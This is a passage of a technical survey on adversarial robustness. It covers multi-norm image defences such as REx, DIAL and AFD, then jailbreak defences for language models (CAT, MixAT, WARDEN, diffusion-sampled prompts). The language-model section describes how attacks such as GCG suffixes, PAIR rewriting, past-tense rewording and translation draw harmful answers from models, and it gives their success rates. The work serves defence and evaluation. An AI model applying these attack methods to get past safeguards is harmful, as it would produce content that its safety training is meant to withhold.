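| $\ell_1$ PGD | 96.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_2$ PGD | 96.8% | 63.5% | 2.2% |
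| $\ell_\infty$ PGD | 44.0% | 10.0% | 59.2% |

Attacks that use the same norm can also differ. Unlike PGD, the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed radius and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network on $\ell_2$ PGD, its accuracy under that attack sometimes rose while its accuracy under $\ell_2$ CW fell.

An attacker can try several attacks and use whichever works, so the natural measure is union accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every attack in a list. It can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks may succeed on different inputs.

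### Average, maximum and multi-steepest descent

Let $A_k(x)$ be the version of image $x$ that attack $k$ produces, and let $R_k(\theta)=\mathbb E[L(f_\theta(A_k(x)),y)]$ be the expected loss under that attack. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against $K$ attacks in 2019:

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R_k(\theta),\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\mathbb E\Big[\max_k L(f_\theta(A_k(x)),y)\Big].$$

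The average is ERM over environments, since it minimises the mean loss over the pooled attacked images. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the maximum as robust optimisation over the same environments, but it is stricter than group DRO, which would minimise $\max_k R_k$. The maximum here is inside the expectation, so each image can have a different worst attack.

Suppose there are two images and two attacks, and each attack fools the network on a different image, with a loss of 2 on that image and 0 on the other. Each attack has an average loss of 1, so the average and group DRO objectives both equal 1. The maximum strategy gives 2, because an attacker who can use both attacks fools the network on every image. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, and union accuracy is zero.

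In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter introduced multi-steepest descent (MSD), which merges the attacks into one. The maximum strategy runs a full $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack on each image and keeps the worst result. MSD instead tries a step in each norm, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and continues from there, so the final perturbation can combine steps from different norms. In their experiments, MSD did better than the other two strategies.

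### Equalising the losses

REx starts from group DRO, which guards against every mixture of the environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), by Krueger and co-workers, allows the mixture weights to be negative, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR_e=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^mR_e .$$

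The right-hand side follows because the worst-case weighting gives every environment the minimum weight and adds all the remaining weight to the one with the highest loss. With losses of 0.3 and 0.5 and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the weights are $-1$ and 2, and the objective is 0.7. Going from the first environment to the second raised the loss by 0.2, and going equally far again would raise it by another 0.2, to 0.7. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives the group DRO objective. As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls, the objective penalises differences between the losses more heavily, and in the limit it requires them to be equal.

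The extrapolated environment may not exist, because negative weights can produce negative probabilities. In practice, Krueger and co-workers prefer a simpler penalty on the variance of the losses. In the form that Ibrahim and colleagues use, the objective is

$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^mR_e+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

Differentiating this shows how the penalty changes training. If $\bar R$ is the mean loss, environment $e$ has the effective weight

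$$\frac1m\big(1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)\big).$$

Suppose four environments have losses of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5. With $\beta=10$, the value Ibrahim and colleagues usually chose, their weights are $-1.75$, $-0.25$, 0.25 and 2.75. A negative weight means that training pushes that loss up. If the first environment contains the clean images, REx lowers performance on them to bring the losses closer together.

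If a model's losses are equal across the known attacks, exaggerating the differences between those attacks should not raise its loss. The model may therefore also resist new attacks that differ from the known ones in similar ways. Equal losses do not ensure high union accuracy, though. In the two-image example, both attacks have the same loss, so the REx penalty is zero even though the attacker always succeeds.

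Krueger and co-workers also prove that, in a linear causal model, a model with equal losses across enough environments must predict from the causes of its target alone. The theorem requires three different interventions on every input variable and the same amount of noise in every environment. They acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish noise from a failure to learn, so it may make predictions equally bad everywhere. This is a concern with attacks because a strong attack is harder than a weak one for any network. On four ordinary domain-generalisation data sets, REx was within a point of ERM. The REx models that Zou and Liu attacked had been trained without perturbations and had almost no robustness.

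### Telling attacks apart

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether different attacks produce different distributions. They attacked the airplane images in CIFAR-10 in nine ways and subtracted the originals to isolate the perturbations. They standardised each perturbation so that its overall size could not be used to identify the attack. They then trained the last layer of a large pretrained image model to classify the perturbations by attack.

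The classifier was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some confusions had simple causes. For instance, the milder CW attack often stopped early and left the image almost unchanged. A strong version of DeepFool, an attack that moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary, looked much like PGD with the same radius, but a classifier trained on just those two attacks told them apart 63% of the time.

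This supports calling the attacks different distributions. It is weaker evidence that they are useful environments, because any two procedures that work differently leave different traces. REx requires the differences between the training attacks to resemble the differences that matter at test time, and the classifier doesn't measure that resemblance.

### What drives the gain on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tuned the learning rate schedule for each method. Averaging used clean images, $\ell_\infty$ PGD, DeepFool and CW. For REx, they used the same four environments and switched on the penalty halfway to the first learning rate cut. For MSD with REx, they started from an MSD-trained network and then used clean images and PGD in three norms, since MSD alone provides only one environment.

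| Test | $\ell_\infty$ training | Average | Average + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 44.8% | 33.5% | 43.1% | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 57.7% | 59.2% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 12/255 | 28.9% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 27.4% | 30.7% |
| CW, $\ell_2$ | 17.4% | 14.5% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
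| Four attacks that no network trained on | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% | 30.3% |
| All attacks together | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 19.6% |

The main result is the rise in union accuracy from 16.9% with $\ell_\infty$ training to 23.5% with averaging and REx. The CW attack accounts for this rise, since the REx network had trained on CW and the $\ell_\infty$ network had not. The $\ell_\infty$ network scores 17.4% under CW alone, so its union accuracy could not be much higher than 16.9%. On the four attacks that no network had trained on, which do not include CW, it scores 28.9%, compared with 27.9% for averaging with REx.

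Training on CW is not enough by itself, since plain averaging also included CW in training and scored only 14.5% against it. The REx penalty evidently matters, but perhaps only because it shifts weight to the hardest attacks. A useful control would be an average with fixed, larger weights on CW and PGD, or group DRO, which Ibrahim and colleagues leave to future work.

Accuracy under CW is also hard to interpret. An attack with no limit on its size should eventually fool any classifier, so the score depends on when the attack stops. With modestly higher attack settings, every network's accuracy was at most 5.3%, and Ibrahim and colleagues excluded that version from the union. They justify using CW by noting that its perturbations are often less visible than those of attacks with a fixed radius, and they report that REx also helps when they discard perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm above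 0.5. Yet under AutoAttack with that same $\ell_2$ radius, averaging with REx is only 0.7 points ahead of $\ell_\infty$ training.

REx does not outperform $\ell_\infty$ training on the standard $\ell_\infty$ test. Under AutoAttack, averaging with REx scores 1.7 points lower, and MSD with REx ties but has 3.4 points lower clean accuracy. At the larger radius of 12/255, MSD with REx leads by 0.9 points. In an earlier round without tuning, both REx versions were ahead at 8/255, with 38.8% and 39.0% against 37.2%, so tuning the baseline removed that advantage.

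The better evidence for REx comes from attacks that do not add a small change to each pixel. Recolouring attacks alter the colours of an image systematically, and spatial attacks shift its pixels slightly. No network had trained on either:

| Test | $\ell_\infty$ training | Average | Average + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
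| Spatial shifts | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 17.6% | 22.7% |

Averaging with REx beats $\ell_\infty$ training by 13 points on the first and almost 20 on the second. These are large differences, though they come from one attack of each kind with fixed settings. REx also improved resistance to CW in untuned networks that had never trained on it. When the training attacks were PGD in three norms, accuracy under CW was 8.7% with averaging and 16.5% with REx, compared with 11.2% for $\ell_\infty$ training.

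On images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, REx recovered most of the accuracy lost through averaging. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 48.2%, still below the 52.3% of $\ell_\infty$ training. The method with the best union accuracy trained on PGD, DeepFool and CW together, which took about eight times as much computation as MSD, with or without the REx penalty.

### The digits and a missing attack

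The improvement on MNIST looks larger. Ibrahim and colleagues report a union accuracy of 25.9% with REx, compared with 3.4% with averaging, but clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 90.0%.

| Test | $\ell_\infty$ training | Average | Average + REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.4% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 55.0% | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 | 19.4% | 7.1% | 64.8% |
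| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 (not in the union) | 5.1% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| All attacks together | 2.7% | 3.4% | 25.9% |

The union includes DeepFool at radius 0.4 but leaves out PGD at the same radius, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider too strong. Both attacks are allowed to make the same changes to an image, so the 64.8% accuracy under DeepFool mainly reflects adversarial examples that DeepFool failed to find. With PGD included, union accuracy could be at most 4.0% with REx and 0.6% with averaging. Excluding radius 0.4 would be reasonable because 0.3 is the usual limit on MNIST, but that reason applies to DeepFool as well as PGD.

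Under AutoAttack at 0.3, which is a fairer comparison, REx scores 16.5 points more than averaging and 3.8 more than $\ell_\infty$ training. But the network is unusually weak for this task. Convolutional networks with ordinary adversarial training keep about 90% accuracy on MNIST under the same attack. MSD, normally a strong baseline, scored only 1.5%, and Ibrahim and colleagues think the fully connected design may be the reason.

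### Environments that move with the model

REx assumes that each environment has a fixed distribution, but adversarial images change whenever the classifier does. Ibrahim and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt in advance that REx would work, since training data that changes over time causes problems in other areas of machine learning.

It also weakens the argument for extrapolation. Equal losses on the current perturbations do not guarantee equal losses on those the attacks will find after the next update, and extrapolating from the current distributions may not produce anything close to the new ones. The model can even equalise the losses by making a strong attack fail without becoming more robust. Results on CIFAR-10 hint slightly at this, as accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD exceeded accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.0 points for averaging with REx and by 2.5 points for $\ell_\infty$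 training.

PGD fits the method better than CW. If PGD finds the worst perturbation, treating it as fixed still gives the correct gradient, as in the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues. A successful CW attack stops just past the decision boundary. If only two classes have appreciable probability there, the correct one has a probability slightly under 1/2 and the loss is slightly above 0.69, however far the attack moved the image. The loss that REx equalises is then a poor measure of robustness to CW, and the theory does not explain the large gain under CW found in experiments.

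### Making attacked features look clean

REx compares losses. Another approach from domain generalisation compares the features inside the network and trains them to be the same for clean and attacked images. Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, add a second classifier that looks at the features and guesses whether the image was attacked. With $g(x)$ for the features, $h$ for this domain classifier and $x'$ for the attacked image, one version of their loss is

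$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(f(x'),f(x))-r\big[\mathrm{CE}(h(g(x)),0)+\mathrm{CE}(h(g(x')),1)\big].$$

The first two terms are the TRADES loss. The domain classifier learns to minimise the bracketed expression, while the rest of the network learns to maximise it. A gradient reversal layer does both in one backward pass by multiplying the gradient by a negative number as it passes from the domain classifier into the features. A second version replaces the KL term with cross-entropy on the attacked image.

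Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, use a similar contest but do not train the classifier on attacked images at all. In each iteration, the program trains the network to classify clean images, then trains a discriminator to separate clean from attacked features, and finally changes the feature extractor so that the discriminator mistakes attacked features for clean ones. Their justification is a bound from the theory of domain adaptation,

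$$\text{error under attack}\ \le\ \text{clean error}+\tfrac12\,d+c ,$$

where $d$ measures how well a classifier from a certain family can separate clean from attacked features, and $c$ does not depend on the choice of classifier.

The term $c$ depends on the features, so it can grow while $d$ shrinks. Suppose that an attack gives every cat the features of a dog and every dog the features of a cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, the two sets of features are identical and $d=0$, but the network gets every attacked image wrong, so $c$ must account for the whole error. Both methods guard against this. Levi and colleagues also train the network to classify attacked images correctly, and Bashivan and colleagues give the discriminator the true label, so it can detect a cat with the features of a dog.

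These are the CIFAR-10 results at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, about 8/255. "DIAL" is the method of Levi and colleagues, and "AFD" is the method of Bashivan and colleagues. AFD has two versions, which use different losses for the discriminator.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
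| WideResNet-34-10 | DIAL, KL version | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | DIAL, cross-entropy version | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | DIAL with AWP | 85.91% | 61.10% | 56.78% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.94% | 53.30% | 43.48% |
| ResNet-18 | AFD, standard version | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% |
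| ResNet-18 | AFD, Wasserstein version | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |

The domain classifier in DIAL adds 0.7 points to TRADES under AutoAttack, and 0.6 when both also use AWP. The variation between three training runs was below 0.2 points, so the gain is probably not due to chance. But the figures for plain TRADES match those of the publicly released network, which may have had different training settings. The gap under PGD is also almost three times as large as under AutoAttack. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the KL version of DIAL beats PGD training by 5.8 points under AutoAttack, but that comparison does not include TRADES.

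Levi and colleagues also report better resistance to unseen $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The improvement comes from the cross-entropy version, which is already 4.5 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images. Under $\ell_2$ PGD with radius 0.5, the cross-entropy version scores 80.5%, PGD training 76.8% and the KL version 76.1%. The first two scores are each about 90% of the corresponding clean accuracy. PGD is also an easy test at this radius, where the $\ell_\infty$-trained network of Ibrahim and colleagues scored 70.0% under $\ell_2$ PGD but 57.7% under AutoAttack.

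AFD does much worse under AutoAttack, the stronger test, than under PGD. Its Wasserstein version leads the ResNet-18 networks by 6 points under PGD, but loses 22 points under AutoAttack and ends up 6 points behind TRADES. Such a drop is a typical sign of gradient masking. When Bashivan and colleagues averaged accuracy over a range of attack sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, their network scored 0.56 to TRADES's 0.32 under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, but 0.24 to 0.25 under AutoAttack. The baselines are weak too, since Li and Liu's ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 48.64% under AutoAttack.

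Bashivan and colleagues argued that their method minimises an upper bound on the error, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound because PGD can miss the worst perturbation. But the program estimates $d$ from perturbations that PGD has found, so it can miss the same cases. No published attack seems to target AFD specifically. AutoAttack is a reasonable test of DIAL, because the domain classifier is not used to classify new images and the rest of the network is ordinary.

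### Invariance across a fixed set of attacks

*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to treating attacks as environments in the original sense, because its perturbations do not change during training. The method puts a second network in front of the unchanged classifier to clean up the image. An encoder turns the attacked image into features, and a discriminator is trained to predict the attack from them. The encoder learns to make the discriminator give every attack the same probability. It also learns to give each attack's features roughly the same Gaussian distribution, which should help with attacks unlike those used in training. A decoder then rebuilds the clean image.

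Training used two versions of PGD, one aimed at a particular wrong class and one at any wrong class. The first tests attacked only the classifier. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the defended system classified 61.3% of images correctly under PGD, 61.1% under AutoAttack and 63.2% under an unseen spatial attack. A PGD-trained network scored 49.0%, 46.3% and 55.1% against the same attacks.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who, unlike these, knew about the network in front. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD aimed at a particular class fell from 98.7% when the attack ignored the defence to 41.5% when it followed gradients through both networks. The PGD-trained network had kept 91.6% under the same kind of attack. For CIFAR-10, they used BPDA, which runs the image through the defence but computes the gradient as if the defence were not there. Accuracy fell to 39.3%, below that of the PGD-trained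 network. On MNIST, BPDA was much weaker than the direct attack, leaving 75.3% accuracy, so the direct attack might well lower the CIFAR-10 figure further.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), explains the problem. The team placed three other image-cleaning networks in front of adversarially trained classifiers and found that they could make the whole system less robust than the classifier alone. In one test, the attacked images were an average $\ell_1$ distance of 7.51 from the originals, and the attack caused the cleaning network to increase that distance to 18.68.

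Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to training examples computed in advance against the classifier alone. Recomputing them against the whole system reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Invariant learning assumes fixed environments. Fixed perturbations satisfy this assumption, but an attacker who responds to the finished defence creates a new environment. Recomputing the perturbations gives better protection but violates the assumption.

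### Adding attacks one at a time

A defender may also learn of new attacks only after deploying a model. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) train a model against one attack and fine-tune it briefly whenever another appears. Without further measures, fine-tuning on the new attack weakens protection against the old one.

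Their remedy comes from a bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks. Let $h(x)$ be the network's vector of class scores, and suppose that the loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance between score vectors. If two attacks turn $x$ into $x_1$ and $x_2$, the triangle inequality gives

$$L(h(x_1),y)-L(h(x_2),y)\ \le\ M\,\|h(x_1)-h(x)\|_2+M\,\|h(x_2)-h(x)\|_2 .$$

If neither attack can move the scores far, the losses under the two attacks must be close. Dai and colleagues therefore penalise the largest distance that the current attack can move the scores. Like REx, this brings the losses under different attacks closer together, but it does so by limiting the effect of each attack, and it never rewards a higher loss on the easy ones. The penalty resembles TRADES with a Euclidean distance instead of the KL divergence. Its weakness is that the bound also contains a term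 for the unknown attack, which training cannot penalise.

The penalty raised union accuracy over $\ell_2$, spatial and recolouring attacks by 5.48 points compared with the same procedure without it. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the gain was up to 7.85 points. Adding random noise to the images instead of searching for the worst perturbation took less compute and helped in the initial training, but fine-tuning preserved the earlier robustness only with the search.

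### Recent results against several norms

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly compares new methods with averaging, MSD and their successors. For example, *Generalist++* (2025) uses averaging, MSD and two later methods, E-AT and RAMP, as its baselines for several norms, but not REx. It also defines "union" differently, as the mean of the accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ AutoAttack. A network with accuracies of 50% and 70% would score 60%, although its true union accuracy could not exceed 50%.

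*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the network's weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's multi-norm method. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, the combination achieved the best union accuracy over $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack at two sets of radii. One set uses an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 and the other uses the usual 8/255, so the two results are not comparable.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) builds a network from several robust "experts" and sends each input to a suitable combination of them. Its union accuracies over the three norms are:

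| Data set | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

ERMC, another recent multi-norm defence, beats MSD by 3.0 and 3.8 points using a different architecture rather than a penalty for differences between attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues' combination of MSD and REx beat plain MSD by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, but they used a different set of attacks, so it is unclear which approach is better. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who can choose among the three norms still defeats the best of these networks on more than four in five images.

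## Distributionally robust training of language models

An adversarial input for a language model is a prompt built to draw out a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse. Two defences from 2026 apply distributional ideas to such prompts. WARDEN is a form of DRO that gives more weight to the training prompts on which the model does worst. Distributional adversarial training adds prompts so that the training set covers more of what people might write. Both build on continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal representation of a prompt instead of the prompt's words.

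### Why prompts have no agreed radius

The radius in an image attack keeps the picture looking the same, so its correct label does not change. But a user who wants a harmful answer has no reason to keep the prompt close to any original. Some attacks append a meaningless string to the request. GCG, the usual attack of this kind, uses gradients to choose the string. Other attacks rewrite the whole request or wrap it in a story. PAIR, for example, has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly.

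Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, and there is no standard distance for deciding which of them are small changes to a given string. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attack gets the model to answer harmfully. Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of judge affects the measured rate. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking depended on the measure of success.

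### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each embedding, with $\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon$. Because embeddings are continuous, the attack can again be limited to a radius and computed with PGD-style steps. They set $\varepsilon$ to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a model's embeddings and take ten steps.

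Let $y^-$ be a harmful answer to prompt $x$ and $y^+$ a refusal. The search looks for the $\delta$ that makes $y^-$ most likely. Their method CAT then minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{ordinary chats}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first part of the loss makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The second keeps the model useful, since a model could otherwise achieve a low loss by refusing everything. The search leaves out the refusal term, so it doesn't quite maximise the loss that training minimises, and the equivalence with DRO over a $W_\infty$ ball is only approximate. CAPO, the paper's other method, doesn't need ordinary chats. It measures how much each answer's probability has changed from the original model and aims for a fixed gap between the two changes, which discourages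 the model from drifting too far.

Training on perturbed embeddings helps against at least some attacks that use real prompts, even though most perturbed embeddings correspond to no text. The perturbations are essential, since robustness did not improve when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a model with CAPO but left them out. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and under GCG, though the p-value of 0.0075 implies that this is based on only four models.

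*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation based on simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under input attacks, and this bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. The bound contains an unspecified constant and applies to a simplified training loss, so it makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size in a real model.

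The main attraction of CAT is that it needs less compute. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG strings, needs about 128 times as many passes through the network for each adversarial example, and 299 times as many over a whole training run, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. The gap in hardware time is much smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

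Dékány and colleagues also found that CAT protected Llama-3-8B against GCG but not against PAIR. It cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, while PAIR's was 67.5% before training and 70.0% after. Their own method, MixAT, paraphrases half of the training prompts persuasively before perturbing the embeddings. The share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded was 82.5% with CAT and 25.0% with MixAT. MixAT's figure rose to 52.5% when all the training attacks were generated in advance, against the undefended model. Fixed perturbations similarly weakened the image defences of Zhou and colleagues.

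### WARDEN and the hardest prompts

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the prompts in a batch. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, May 2026) replaces this average with a worst case over an f-divergence ball, an ambiguity set that contains only reweighted versions of the data. Its method, WARDEN, can be added to any of the three.

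In each step, the base method perturbs a batch of $B$ prompts and computes their losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$. With the KL divergence and a budget $\rho$, the program then minimises

$$\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).$$

The small constant $\kappa$ prevents division by zero. As in the KL reweighting of images, each prompt's weight is exponential in its loss, with temperature $\lambda+\kappa$. Training either updates $\lambda$ slowly along with the model or solves for its best value in every batch. In the second version, the best $\lambda$ makes the weights' KL divergence from equal weights exactly $\rho$, unless $\lambda$ reaches zero first.

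Suppose that three prompts have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. With $\rho=0.1$, solving for $\lambda$ gives the fourth prompt a weight of 0.46 instead of the uniform 0.25. When $\lambda$ is learned instead, it starts at 5, which gives the fourth prompt a weight of only 0.33.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The table shows attack success rates with and without WARDEN. The WARDEN results are for the version that solves for $\lambda$, except for MixAT, where they tested only the learned version. AutoDAN is an automated attack that produces readable prompts. The last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

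| Model | Base method | Direct request | Human-written attacks | AutoDAN | GCG | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 2.5% → 2.5% | 2.5% → 2.0% | 2.5% → 0% | 22.5% → 20.0% | 90.0% → 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 25.0% → 17.5% | 13.0% → 8.5% | 30.0% → 17.5% | 22.5% → 5.0% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 2.5% → 0% | 2.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |
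| Mistral-7B | CAT | 2.5% → 2.5% | 2.5% → 0.5% | 2.5% → 2.5% | 32.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 67.5% → 32.5% | 29.0% → 7.5% | 25.0% → 15.0% | 55.0% → 27.5% | 97.5% → 95.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 2.5% → 2.5% | 2.5% → 1.0% | 5.0% → 2.5% | 32.5% → 20.0% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 85.0% → 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 2.5% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 0% | 22.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 100% |
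| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 12.5% → 5.0% | 90.0% → 100% |

WARDEN helps most where the base method leaves the model vulnerable. The clearest case is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where adding WARDEN cut the average success rate over the four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% with little change in the utility scores. Many of the other gains are only a few prompts. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, WARDEN reduced the number of requests on which GCG succeeded from nine to seven, but GCG had succeeded on only four against the undefended model. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN lowered the average success rate from 7.5% for the authors' retrained CAT model to 6.3%, but the rate for the CAT model that Xhonneux and colleagues released is 5.0%.

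Zhang and colleagues also tuned $\rho$ and $\kappa$ separately for each model, with $\rho$ ranging from 0.05 to 0.8, but left the base methods at their usual settings. When they varied $\rho$ for CAPO on Mistral-7B, the success rate was lowest near 0.1 and rose at larger values, probably because a few prompts then dominated each batch.

Another ablation on the same model compares three ways of setting $\lambda$. The average success rate was 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% when it was learned from a starting value of 5, and 20.6% when it was solved for in every batch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adapting $\lambda$ matters. But at the published learning rate of 0.001, $\lambda$ should have moved only a little from 5 over CAPO's 360 training steps, so the first two methods are nearly the same. The 17-point gap between them suggests that results vary a lot from run to run, and the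 paper gives only one figure per setting.

Reweighting should add almost no compute, since it involves one loss per prompt and a one-dimensional search. Zhang and colleagues say their method uses about as much compute in total as the base methods, but they report only a combined figure of at least 1,162 GPU-hours for all their experiments. Most of the compute depends on the base method. On Zephyr-7B, Dékány and colleagues needed about 13 GPU-hours for CAT and 8 for MixAT, which runs for fewer steps.

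### Sampling prompts that the training set lacks

WARDEN cannot give weight to kinds of prompt missing from its training data. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (February 2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues consider such gaps the main reason adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They divide the failure of adversarial training into two errors. The training prompts may be too narrow a sample of what people write, and the search around each prompt may miss its worst perturbation. Continuous training addresses only the second error.

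Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model to widen the sample. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but a diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also produce a prompt given an answer. They fix the opening of a harmful answer and sample 1,000 prompts that could have led to it. They test these on the model they want to defend and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful answers. Doing this for 100 kinds of harmful behaviour gives 1,600 prompts. They then apply CAT to these prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary chats. They set the embedding radius so high that only the number of search steps limits the perturbation.

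"Distributional" therefore means something different here than in DRO. The method is designed to estimate the true distribution of harmful prompts more accurately, and it then minimises an average loss over that estimate, with a separate worst case around each prompt. It has no ambiguity set and no adversary who chooses a distribution.

Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, the risk on the true distribution differs from the risk on the diffusion model's prompts by at most $2M\tau$. The term $\tau$ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of true and generated prompts for a given answer, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Two losses in this range can't differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\tau$ is well below 1. They don't measure $\tau$, and keeping only the 16 most effective of 1,000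 prompts moves the training data away from the distribution the theorem covers.

They tested the method on 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. The random edits in the table scramble the text of a prompt in up to 1,000 ways, and the direct attack samples 1,000 answers to the unchanged request. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. XSTest measures how often a model helps with harmless requests that may look dangerous.

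| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
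| Llama-3-8B | Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
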